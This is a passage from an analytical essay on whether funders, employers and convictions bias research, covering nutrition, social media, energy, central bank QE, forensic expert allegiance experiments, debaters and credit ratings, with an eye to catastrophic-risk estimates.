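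Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues admit that they did not test which reading was right. The independent reviewers could have been the biased ones, because of prejudice against a product they thought unhealthy. Lesser and colleagues had answered this kind of objection by arguing that scientists' personal biases tend to cancel out, since one person makes a career by defending a theory and another by attacking it, whereas a company's funding always biases research in the same direction. That argument is persuasive when a field has rival camps, but less so when most of a profession already agrees, as nutritionists may about soft drinks.

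Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks offer a better check because they had sponsors with opposing interests. Mandrioli and colleagues found that all four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached conclusions favourable to sweeteners, while all four funded by competitors in the sugar and water industries reached unfavourable ones. Of the 23 reviews with no industry funding, 15 reached favourable conclusions. As with the statin trials, the industry-funded conclusions matched the sponsor's interest. Prejudice against business cannot explain why reviews funded by two groups of businesses reached opposite conclusions, though eight reviews is a very small sample.

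Five of the 31 reviews reached favourable conclusions from unfavourable results. None of the five had industry sponsorship, but all had at least one author with a financial tie to the food industry. Thirteen of the 31 had authors who did not disclose such ties. A study that relies on declared funding alone will count some of these reviews as independent, and so may underestimate the funding effect.

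### The pooled evidence

*Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016), by Nicholas Chartres and colleagues, reviews 12 reports that compared nutrition studies with and without food-industry sponsorship. In the eight reports that examined conclusions, covering 340 studies, sponsored studies were more likely to reach favourable conclusions (risk ratio 1.31, confidence interval 0.99 to 1.72).

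The interval includes 1, so the pooled estimate is compatible with sponsorship having no effect. The evidence for nutrition is weaker than for drugs because it comes from far fewer studies, but the estimate of 1.31 is almost the same as Cochrane's figure for drug and device conclusions. The work of Lesser and of Bes-Rastrollo also meets the entry criteria for this analysis, so the pooled figure is not an independent check on their results.

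There is even less evidence on whether sponsorship affects results. Two reports tested for a link between sponsorship and statistically significant results in the sponsor's favour, and neither found one. A third found that sponsored studies reported smaller effects of soft drinks on weight and energy intake. None of the five reports that assessed study quality found that it differed by sponsor.

### Red meat

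A newer review, *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest* (López-Moreno, Fresán and Marchena-Giráldez, 2025), is more striking. It examined clinical trials of unprocessed red meat and cardiovascular risk. Of the 44 studies, 29 (66%) had links to the meat industry, as Food Politics noted. The review's main statistic is an "odds ratio" of 3.75 (interval 1.62 to 8.67) for a favourable or neutral outcome, although that seems to be the wrong name for it.

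Butler, in *The Meat Industry’s Secret Assault on Public Health*, a page from the vegan campaign group Viva!, puts the share of independent studies with neutral outcomes at 27% and with unfavourable ones at 73%. That fits 4 and 11 of the remaining 15. If all 29 linked studies were favourable or neutral, the ratio of proportions would be

(29/29) / (4/15) = 3.75

and its interval would be the published one, to within rounding. So the figure is almost certainly a risk ratio, and "nearly 4 times more likely" is for once the right way to put it. A true odds ratio would be infinite, because no linked study would have had an unfavourable outcome.

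The difference probably comes more from the choice of comparator, which also matters in drug trials, than from interpretation. Industry-funded trials compared red meat with other animal protein, which López-Moreno and colleagues think may hide the benefit of eating less red meat. A trial of beef against chicken, for example, can't show the effect of replacing beef with beans. The researchers also rated the quality of the evidence as low or very low.

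Industry money is less common in meat research as a whole. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* covers 500 studies of meat and health, of which 78 declared an industry tie. For another 99, it was impossible to tell whether there was one. Of the 63 that declared industry funding, only three reported that the sponsor took an active part in the design or analysis.

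### Comparing the two fields

The table puts these findings on one scale. Where a study reported only counts, the ratio and interval are calculated from them. For red meat, the table uses the reconstructed counts.

| Evidence | What suited the sponsor | With industry ties | Others | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive smoking, reviews | Conclusion of no harm | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 | 7.0 (3.9–12.6) |
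| Sugary drinks, reviews | Conclusion that no link is established | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 5.0 (1.3–19.3) |
| Sweetened drinks, reviews | Favourable conclusion | 4 of 4 | 15 of 23 | 1.5 (1.1–2.1) |
| Sweetened drinks, reviews | Favourable results | 3 of 4 | 1 of 23 | 17 (2.3–127) |
| Soft drinks, juice and milk, experiments | No unfavourable conclusion | 16 of 16 | 12 of 19 | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) |
| Red meat, trials | Favourable or neutral outcome | 29 of 29 | 4 of 15 | 3.75 (1.6–8.7) |
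| Nutrition, pooled | Favourable conclusion | – | – | 1.31 (0.99–1.72) |

The sweetener reviews seem to show a far larger effect on results than on conclusions, the opposite of what Yank and colleagues found for blood-pressure drugs, but neither figure is as informative as it looks. The ratio for results would have fallen from 17 to about 9 if one more independent review had had favourable results, and the coders counted 12 of the 31 reviews as not favourable because they could not classify their results. The ratio for conclusions could not have been higher than 1.5, because 15 of the 23 independent reviews had favourable conclusions. That number is high because Mandrioli and colleagues counted "inconclusive" as favourable. The same comparison cannot be made for tobacco because Barnes and Bero recorded only conclusions.

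The gap between tobacco and food may partly come from how researchers defined a tie to industry. Barnes and Bero used what they knew of authors' dealings with tobacco companies, whereas most of the nutrition studies relied on authors' own disclosures. Cigarette makers also all wanted the same answer about passive smoking, while food companies compete, and a sugar producer may fund research that finds harm from sweeteners. Pooling studies of many foods also mixes strong effects with weak ones, whereas the tobacco figure comes from a single question on which the industry had concentrated its money for years.

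*Industry-funded research #4*, a Food Politics piece by the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle, suggests that food companies have most influence on the research question and on how the answer is worded. Trade associations often invite Nestle to apply for money to "demonstrate the benefits" of a product, and she finds that funded studies tend to report null results as good news. She chose the studies herself, so they show how the influence can work rather than how common it is. Tobacco researchers could investigate this influence more closely because the courts gave them millions of pages of company documents. Without similar access to food companies' files, nobody can say how often reviews of soft drinks were redrafted as Sullivan's was.

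## Policy research: companies, governments and causes as funders

Unlike tobacco and food companies, the donors who fund estimates of catastrophic risk usually have a cause to support rather than a product to sell. If the funding effect depends on a commercial stake, it may not apply to the research they fund. Public policy research can help test this because companies, public institutions and charities all fund it.

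### Social media companies

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) searched public records for ties between Meta, X, Google or Microsoft and the 1,210 authors of 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. It counted an author as tied to a company if the company had funded or employed them, or if they had worked with its staff, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

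They found a tie for 49% of the articles, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The 49% is partly due to the counting rule, which required only one author with a tie. Only 21% of authors had one, but a random group of three would have a 51% chance (1 − 0.79³) of including at least one who did. A tie to Google also counted even if the article was about Twitter. On the other hand, public records miss many ties. The researchers could compare the records with CVs for academics who had edited the articles, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics.

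About a third of the articles with an academic editor had an editor with a tie, and none of those ties appeared in print. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 80% of all the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This figure is less certain than the 49%, because they assumed that anonymous reviewers had ties as often as the 82 reviewers whose names were public.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the articles by topic into five groups, based on the works they cited, but did not assess whether the articles' conclusions were right. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which tended to use experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This suits the companies, since experiments on sharing direct attention to users' choices rather than to product design. But research on mental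 health, where the companies also have a lot to lose, had about the expected share of ties.

The tilt could have arisen because companies changed researchers' priorities, or because they supported researchers whose priorities already suited them, as in Holman and Bruner's model. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Outsiders also can't easily check the ties, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues have kept the dataset private to avoid identifying individuals. They disclosed that two of them belong to a research centre that has received funding and computing credits from Microsoft.

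Articles with ties to industry got about twice as much attention in citations, news stories and policy documents as articles without them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that 12% of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may choose better researchers or give them better computers, so the higher citation rate is not evidence of bias, but any slant in company-funded work would reach more readers.

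### Gas companies and university energy centres

Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, tried to measure slant directly. They used a program called VADER to score the tone of 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned an energy source, taken from reports by 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. Centres that relied heavily on fossil fuel companies for funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables, and about as positively as the American Gas Association, a trade group. Centres less dependent on this money were more positive about solar and hydro power than about gas. The centres that relied heavily on fossil fuel companies also used more positive language when they mentioned their funders by name.

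Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, reject the study's main conclusion. Bordoff works at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, which Almond and colleagues had listed among the centres with particularly large oil and gas donations. (Heal and Almond are at Columbia too.)

One of their objections is that VADER rates the mood of a whole sentence rather than its attitude to gas. It gives a very positive score to a sentence saying that everybody is happy to have got rid of natural gas. About a third of the extracts that Bordoff and Heal examined were captions, page headers and text jumbled together from two columns, rather than sentences. One of the highest scores for gas in the Columbia centre's reports went to a list of references. When they asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in 1,556 of the centre's extracts, it rated 24% as positive, compared with VADER's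 68%.

These are serious faults, but they don't explain the difference between centres. VADER presumably made the same kinds of mistake with every centre's reports, and errors spread evenly across centres would obscure a difference rather than create one. Bordoff and Heal used ChatGPT only on Columbia's extracts, so someone would have to rescore the other centres too to find out whether the gap remains with a better tool.

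Their objection to the comparison is harder to answer. The Columbia centre writes about gas markets, pipelines and Russian exports, while many of the centres in the comparison group concentrate on climate change. A report on how Europe will replace Russian gas will use different language about gas than a report on methane leaks, whoever pays for it. But adjusting for topic would not fully solve the problem, because donors may influence which topics a centre takes up.

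The results for other fuels also fit the theory badly. The less fossil-funded centres wrote more favourably about oil than the fossil-funded ones did, even though most of the donors earn far more from oil than from gas. The less fossil-funded centres were also more positive about gas than about wind. A defender of the theory could answer that companies have promoted gas as a cleaner "transition fuel" and have less hope of improving oil's image. That may be true, but it would be more convincing if somebody had predicted it before seeing the results.

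Bordoff and Heal acknowledge in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025) that Almond and colleagues never claimed to have causal evidence. According to the Columbia centre's *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*, the donations it receives are general gifts that it can spend as it chooses. Such gifts make it harder for a donor to dictate a conclusion, but a centre that hopes for another gift still has a reason not to offend the donor.

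The study is weak evidence that gas industry funding changes conclusions, but its evidence on disclosure is stronger. Only 23% of the reports that the centres at Columbia, MIT and Stanford published between 2009 and 2020 acknowledged their funding.

### Central banks and their own policy

Central banks have an interest in defending their policies, even though they have no product to market. After the 2008 financial crisis, several adopted quantitative easing (QE), creating money to buy bonds in the hope of raising output and inflation. Much of the research on whether QE works comes from economists employed by central banks.

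*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of quantitative easing and similar programmes in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

| Average finding | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rise in output, whole programme | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Peak rise in prices, whole programme | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Peak rise in output for each 1% of GDP spent | 0.28% | 0.11% |
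| Peak rise in prices for each 1% of GDP spent | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Share of studies with a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |

The gap remained after Fabo and colleagues controlled for the country and for the number and experience of the authors. With these controls, papers written entirely by central bankers reported a peak rise in output 0.72 percentage points higher than papers by academics did, and a peak rise in prices 1.28 points higher. The difference for output is significant only at the 10% level. Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their abstracts.

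How the economists tested for significance may partly explain the contrast in the last row of the table. Central bankers were about 20 percentage points less likely to use the usual 95% confidence interval, so more of them applied a laxer standard, as Meta's researchers did in their study of well-being.

Fabo and colleagues then examined the central bankers' careers. Of the 33 changes in an author's job record within five years of a paper's release, 19 were promotions, 4 were demotions and 10 left the author at the same rank. An estimate of the effect on output that was one standard deviation larger was associated with a gain of about 0.6 of a rank, where one rank is the step from economist to senior economist.

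This fits the idea that banks reward convenient findings, but the evidence is fragile. Estimates of inflation were not linked to promotion. The link for output is also no longer statistically significant when the sample includes authors with no recorded change of job, although some of those records may be out of date.

The German Bundesbank offers a better test, because its leaders publicly opposed QE. If researchers lean towards their employer's view, those at the Bundesbank should find smaller effects. Their estimates of the peak rise in output were on average 0.88 percentage points lower than academics' estimates, while those from other central banks were higher than academics'. This pattern matches the employers' views, much as results in the statin trials favoured the manufacturer. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output, so this is very weak evidence.

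Another test went against the theory, since economists were no more optimistic about QE by their own bank than about QE elsewhere. But few papers covered more than one country, so Fabo and colleagues could easily have missed a difference.

Managers at central banks have opportunities to influence research. Of 24 banks that answered a survey, 17 said that managers at least sometimes assign topics, and nine said that managers review every paper before its release. Much of this involvement may only improve the papers. But at the World Bank, according to *The Economist*, officials blocked a study that had passed internal review. The study had found that foreign aid payments were followed by jumps in the recipient countries' deposits in financial havens. It came out in February 2020 after a long delay.

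Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, argue that a few very large estimates may account for the gap between central bankers' and academics' estimates of QE's effects. In an invented example, five academic papers each find an effect of 0.1%, while five central bank papers find 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.9%. The averages are 0.10% and 0.28%, but the median in both groups is 0.1%. When Weale and Wieladek used methods that give extreme estimates less weight, the actual gap in the estimated effect on output of QE worth 1% of GDP fell from 0.16 percentage points to 0.06 or 0.02, depending on the method, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The findings on tone and careers held up.

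In a second article, *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo and colleagues replied that the extreme estimates were not mistakes. Many came from respected journals, and leading central bankers, including Ben Bernanke, had relied on some of them in speeches. They also found a gap at every level of the estimates, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. For the peak effect on output, the gap was 0.77 percentage points near the bottom and 1.87 near the top.

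Both sides have a stake in the question. Weale and Wieladek wrote papers on quantitative easing while at the Bank of England, and Weale's is among the studies with very large estimates. Three of the four people who criticised central bank research have ties to Slovakia's central bank, so they are unlikely to be hostile outsiders.

The two positions are compatible. The most optimistic estimates come mainly from central banks, but a typical central bank paper may be only slightly more optimistic than a typical academic one. The extreme estimates may matter more for the public, because officials and newspapers repeat them. It is unclear which group is closer to the truth. It is also unclear whether working at a central bank changes economists' views, since those who already believe in intervention may choose to work there.

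### Causes

Researchers can also slant evidence because they think the cause is good. Mark Cope and David Allison named this white hat bias, after the hats that heroes wore in Westerns (FoodNavigator, *Study claims obesity research is distorted*, 2009). In *White hat bias* (2010), they defined it as distorting information for what people may see as "righteous ends". Their examples came from research on whether sugary drinks cause obesity and whether breastfeeding protects against it.

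For drinks, they examined how later papers cited two earlier studies. Lusk's *Do Scientists Mislead?* quotes their explanation that both studies found statistically significant results on some measures of body weight but not others, which let later writers choose which results to report. Fewer than a third of the citing papers reported the overall findings accurately, and more than two-thirds exaggerated the evidence that drinking less would reduce weight.

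The American Beverage Association, the soft drink industry's trade body, gave those proportions in *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*, a statement publicising the paper. Critics told Good Morning America that Allison's doubts about the harm of soda came from his financial ties to Coca-Cola, Pepsi and the association. The paper also had support from the US National Institutes of Health.

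Allison's ties are a good reason to check the paper, which anyone can do by looking up the two studies and the papers that cite them. But even an accurate count doesn't establish a motive, because scientists may exaggerate earlier findings just as often on subjects that nobody feels strongly about. Cope and Allison only conjectured that the motives were righteous zeal and indignation at industry.

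*The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who review research on commercial products and health, calls the charge of white hat bias "considerably over-stated" and says financial conflicts are more damaging. In support it cites a 2018 review of studies on sugary drinks, in which 13 of 14 industry-linked articles reached weak or null conclusions about harm, compared with 22 of 119 others. The review reported an odds ratio of 57.3, and the same counts give a risk ratio of about 5.

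That gap is large, but it doesn't show which bias is worse. If industry-linked researchers understated the harm and the others overstated it, both errors would widen the gap. The 2018 review compared the articles with the consensus that health organisations later reached. By that standard the industry-linked researchers were further from the truth, but anyone who suspects white hat bias will also doubt the consensus.

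A better way to study conviction is to give people with different views the same data. The economist George Borjas and the sociologist Nate Breznau analysed an experiment in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, tested whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The organisers had first asked the researchers for their views on immigration policy. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support for welfare than teams that opposed it.

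No sponsor stood to gain from either answer. The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models in total and differed in which ones they chose. Other participants gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views on either side. The researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the teams could have contributed. Still, the experiment rules out differences in data and in the question asked as explanations, which none of the studies of funders could do. Fabo and colleagues cite related work in which economists' estimates of how much government spending stimulates the economy varied with their nationality or politics.

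Donors can also combine conviction and money by paying for research on causes they care about. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, 2024) reviews research on fossil fuel companies' role in universities. The review's funders include the High Tide Foundation, a philanthropy concerned with climate change. A reader who is wary of an energy centre because of its funding from the gas industry should be equally wary of this review.

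### Money, employment and conviction

Only the studies of social media and energy centres look at funding from outside sponsors, and in both the sponsors were companies. The QE comparison is about who employs the researchers, while white hat bias and the immigration experiment are about what researchers believe.

| Research | What set the researchers apart | What differed | Main alternative explanation |
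|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Ties to technology companies | Topics | Companies chose researchers with suitable interests |
| Energy centres | Fossil fuel donations | Tone | The centres write about different subjects |
| QE | Working for a central bank | Estimates and tone | Believers in intervention join central banks |
| Immigration | Views on immigration policy | Estimates | The teams differed in other ways |

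None of this research compares studies funded by cause-driven donors to other studies of the same question. The QE findings suggest that research can be slanted even when the funder has no commercial stake, and the immigration experiment suggests that it may be slanted even without a funder.

In research on catastrophic risk, a researcher's beliefs, employer and funder often all favour the same conclusion. Someone at an institute may believe that the danger is great, work for a director who agrees, and depend on a donor who founded the institute for that reason. If this person gives a high estimate, anyone comparing estimates by funder will attribute it to the money, while anyone surveying researchers' beliefs will attribute it to conviction. The most useful people for separating these influences would be those for whom they conflict, such as a sceptic with a grant from a worried donor.

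A foundation that has committed hundreds of millions of dollars to preventing an AI catastrophe resembles a central bank in that it has a past decision to defend, and researchers can guess which findings would justify that decision. But the foundation usually has less control over the researchers. Its grantees can generally publish without its approval, while two-thirds of the central banks that answered the survey require the head of research to approve every research paper before it is released.

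## Whether experts' risk judgments shift towards whoever pays

A funder can change what the public hears just by choosing researchers who already agree with it. Many critics of funded estimates also claim that a person's own judgment shifts after someone hires them, and that it shifts most where there are few data to constrain it. Experiments that randomly assign people to sides can test this claim.

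### How data hold an estimate in place

Suppose an expert wants to estimate a rate, such as how often a certain kind of machine fails. Before seeing any data she has an opinion, m, called her prior, and she trusts it as much as she would trust k observations. She then sees n real observations with an average of x. A sensible estimate is the weighted average

(k·m + n·x) / (k + n)

If her employer's wishes push her prior up by b, the estimate rises by

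b × k / (k + n)

which is the push times the prior's weight. If the prior counts as one observation, a push of 10 percentage points has these effects:

| Real observations | Weight of the prior | Shift in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 points |
| 1 | 1/2 | 5 points |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1 point |
| 99 | 1/100 | 0.1 points |

Human extinction belongs in the top row, so the critics are right that nothing would weaken the influence of money on such an estimate. But nothing would weaken any other influence on it either, and the formula gives no reason to think that money explains a larger share of the disagreement between experts.

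The formula also applies only to rates and averages. When evidence bears on whether a single claim is true, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so a push that doubles the prior odds also doubles the final odds, however much evidence arrives. Evidence that favours a claim by 100 to 1 turns even odds into a probability of 99.0%, and doubled odds into 99.5%. The difference is small only because both probabilities are close to 100%, and the push makes a larger difference when the evidence is weak or mixed.

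Finally, the formula assumes that the employer can't influence how the expert reads the data. A large body of data protects an estimate from the employer's influence only if people agree on how to read it. Reviewers of the research on passive smoking had plenty of published studies to work from, and their conclusions still differed by affiliation.

### Forensic experts hired by an imaginary client

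Twenty American states can confine sex offenders who seem likely to reoffend after their prison sentences end. The prosecution and the defence each hire psychologists, who often score the same man on the same scales. According to Palo Alto University, an early study of real trials found that opposing experts' scores on a psychopathy scale had an intraclass correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The scores tended to favour the side that had hired the expert.

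Lawyers could produce this pattern by shopping for sympathetic experts, or experts' judgments could shift towards the side that hired them (an allegiance effect). Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) argue in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that only a true experiment can distinguish the two explanations. They had already run one with two colleagues and reported it in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

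The researchers offered free training on two risk scales to forensic psychologists and psychiatrists who would return to do paid consulting. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up and 108 came back about three weeks later. Each met a lawyer for 15 minutes, scored up to four case files and was paid $400. The lawyer told some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence. In fact there was no client, everyone received the same files, and the researchers had assigned the sides at random.

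The lawyer's talk was mildly partisan. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) quotes both versions. As a defense lawyer, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and as a prosecutor, he said that the offenders he brought to trial were a select group, more likely than others to reoffend. In both roles he hinted that more work would follow. Four participants guessed the ruse, and the researchers discarded their data.

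The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more room for opinion than the Static-99R. PCL-R scores go up to 40, and the scorer has to judge, for example, whether someone is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R is an actuarial scale with a maximum of 12 points, most of them for facts on record, such as earlier convictions.

| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| What the scorer does | Judges personality | Adds points for recorded facts |
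| Prosecution experts' scores compared with defence experts' | About 3 points higher in each of the three main cases | Higher, but by a statistically significant amount in only one case of four |
| Opposing pairs more than two standard errors apart in the expected direction | 29% | 18–20% |

The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85). If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no allegiance.

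The 29% figure has drawn the most attention because the scale's known measurement error implies that fewer than 3% of pairs should differ by more than six points in the expected direction. That comparison overstates the effect of allegiance, because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. In one case, prosecution experts' scores ran from about 12 to 35 and defence experts' from about 17 to 34. If the average gap is 3 points and 29% of pairs differ by more than six points in the expected direction, the gaps must have a standard deviation of about 5.4 points across pairs. With that much spread and no allegiance, ordinary inconsistency between experts would still put about 13% of pairs more than six points apart in that direction, so allegiance roughly doubled the number of large disagreements.

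The experts were assigned to sides at random, so lawyers choosing sympathetic experts can't explain the gap. Experts who were already harsh or lenient should have ended up on both sides in similar numbers. The researchers also found no difference between the groups' attitudes to the confinement laws. Something that happened after the assignment must have moved the scores.

It is less clear why the experts' judgments shifted towards the side that hired them. Both sides paid the same fee, so the experiment tests the effect of working for one client or the other, not the effect of being paid. The experts might have wanted more work, felt loyal to their side or believed what the lawyer told them. Believing the prosecutor would have given them a legitimate reason to expect the men to be dangerous, but little reason to rate a man as more glib based on his file.

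Self-selection probably adds to the effect in real courts. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About two-thirds would take capital cases from the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 18 (9%) would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for all three. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. A lawyer can therefore hire an expert who already favours their side, and being hired can then shift the expert's judgment a little further.

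### Room for opinion in an actuarial scale

A Static-99R score means little to a judge until an evaluator translates it into a chance of reoffending. The evaluator does this by looking up how often past offenders with the same score committed another sexual offence. The scale's developers supply four comparison groups, and the evaluator decides which one best matches the offender.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of offenders with a certain score in a routine group reoffend within five years, and that 25% of offenders with the same score in a high-risk group reoffend within ten. The odds of reoffending are three times as high in the second case.

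Caroline Chevalier and colleagues asked 109 evaluators how they report Static-99R risk scores, in a survey described in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred routine comparison groups, five-year reoffending rates and statements of uncertainty, while those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred high-risk groups and ten-year rates. Evaluators at state agencies fell in between, though nearer the prosecution. Nobody assigned the evaluators to sides, so the differences may come from who chose to work for whom. The survey still shows that opinion can affect how evaluators report scores from a seemingly mechanical procedure. Forecasters of catastrophic risk also have to choose comparison cases and a time period.

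### Clear and unclear evidence

If experts are easier to sway when they have to use judgment, their allegiance to the side that hired them should be weaker where the evidence points clearly one way. McAuliff and Arter studied this in experts who assessed children's testimony about sexual abuse and the police interviews that produced it. Allegiance seemed more likely when the evidence was not blatantly flawed, according to the abstract in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, whose headline reverses the finding. Defence and prosecution experts had less to disagree about when an interview was obviously leading.

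The results on the two scales in the 2013 experiment fit this pattern, and the comparison is a good one because the same people scored the same offenders on both. The weighted average doesn't fully explain the results, though. In that formula, scarce data increase the employer's influence and the ordinary disagreement between experts by the same factor, so the influence should look no bigger when measured in standard deviations. On the PCL-R it did look bigger. Perhaps experts are more easily influenced when nobody could show that their score is wrong.

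Other experiments have not consistently produced allegiance. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people in Germany a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them that they had been hired by the defence, the court or the alleged victim's lawyer. The three groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence put more stress on evidence that weakened the child's statement than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier projects that sent participants letters from one side or the other. The letters produced allegiance in one project but not the other.

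These were weaker tests. More than half of the German participants were students, they earned a voucher for €5 or €7, and they knew they were taking part in a study. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. Still, the result suggests that a sponsor may influence a report's arguments without changing its headline number, and readers who compare only the numbers would miss this influence.

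### Debaters who believed their own side

At international debating competitions, organisers assign each team at random to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (*Self-Persuasion*, 2021) used this random assignment to test whether arguing for a position changes what people think is true. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, on 19 motions about subjects such as geoengineering and the regulation of technology companies.

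The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for Britain in the Schengen Area. Debaters could win money for accurate estimates, and the payment rule rewarded them for reporting what they actually believed.

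Before debaters knew which side of a motion they would argue, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the motion put the probability of facts that supported it about 7 points higher than those arguing against it, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap was still 5 points after an hour of hearing the other side, and most of that remained the next day.

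The gap on factual questions was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 among the more experienced. But both groups became equally overconfident about the strength of their side's case, as measured by their predictions of how teams on the same side would do in other rooms.

At two of the tournaments, the prize for an accurate answer was €5 for some questions and €50 for others. Schwardmann and colleagues describe the effect as robust to this tenfold increase, which slightly overstates the evidence. The gap was 0.6 points larger with the bigger prize, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from roughly −5.4 to 6.6, so the bigger prize could have removed most of the 7.5-point gap found with the small prize without the study detecting the change. The incentive to avoid bias was also much smaller than €50. Debaters were about 4 percentage points less likely to win than the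 competition's judges, who answered the same questions without a side to argue, so their bias cost them an average of about €2 on a €50 question.

These debaters' beliefs changed because they had to argue a case, not because a client paid them to hold an opinion. The nearest equivalent in work on catastrophic risk is someone who campaigns about a danger or speaks for a company accused of causing one. A researcher who takes a grant and publishes quietly has less of a case to argue. The effect was also only about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies of the same effect, which is a reason to be cautious about striking laboratory results.

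### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists have to decide whether a chemical that causes cancer in rats will also cause it in people, usually without much human evidence. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed American toxicologists on this and related questions. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) later repeated the survey in Canada, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) did so in Britain. The table gives the share who agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will do so in humans.

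| Survey | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

The order fits the employers' interests, but the gap shrank after the first survey. In the British survey, which had the largest sample, industry and university toxicologists differed by 9.6 points, with a rough 95% interval of −4 to 23, so on this question alone the result is compatible with no difference.

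The surveys also included a question on whether an animal's reaction to a chemical is, in general, a reliable guide to a human's. In Britain, 51.7% of industry toxicologists agreed that it is, compared with 36.9% of academics. When the question specified that the animals had developed cancer, agreement fell to 29.7% in industry but hardly changed among academics. In Canada, agreement fell by 26 percentage points in industry and 13 in universities. Industry toxicologists were therefore more sceptical of animal tests that found cancer, rather than of animal tests in general.

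That looks like motivated reasoning, but it could also reflect expertise. Laboratories often give animals very large doses, which can cause cancer in ways that small doses would not, and 85.5% of the British toxicologists as a whole agreed that such studies overestimate the risk to humans for this reason. People who test products for a living may know this problem best and allow for it most consistently.

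The groups differed in other ways too. Women, who generally rated chemical risks higher than men did, made up 38% of the British academics but only 23% of those in industry. Academics also did more research and less risk assessment. The surveys have no neutral group, since even government toxicologists work for organisations that regulate chemicals and may lean towards seeing something to regulate. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the American survey, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic call the differences by employer "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". That is plausible, but the surveys did not test it by varying the ambiguity. Virologists' estimates of the danger from their own laboratories present a similar difficulty.

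### Credit ratings

Credit ratings are judgments of risk, and the party being rated usually pays for them. Unlike estimates of extinction risk, they can eventually be checked against what happens. The best-studied cases are collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), bundles of loans and bonds that banks sold in slices, or tranches, before the financial crisis of 2008. The safest tranches carried the top rating, AAA. To rate a tranche, an agency had to assume how often the loans would default and how likely they were to default together. Nobody had much experience of a crisis in which many loans defaulted at once, so these assumptions required a good deal of judgment.

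Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments with different financial incentives at the same rating agency. The department that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored the deals afterwards. Changes in the underlying loans, long delays between the two departments' reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference. Deals that had received the more favourable assumptions were also more likely to lose their ratings later, which suggests that the ratings department was too optimistic rather than the monitoring department too pessimistic. Research on funding can rarely check judgments against later outcomes in this way.

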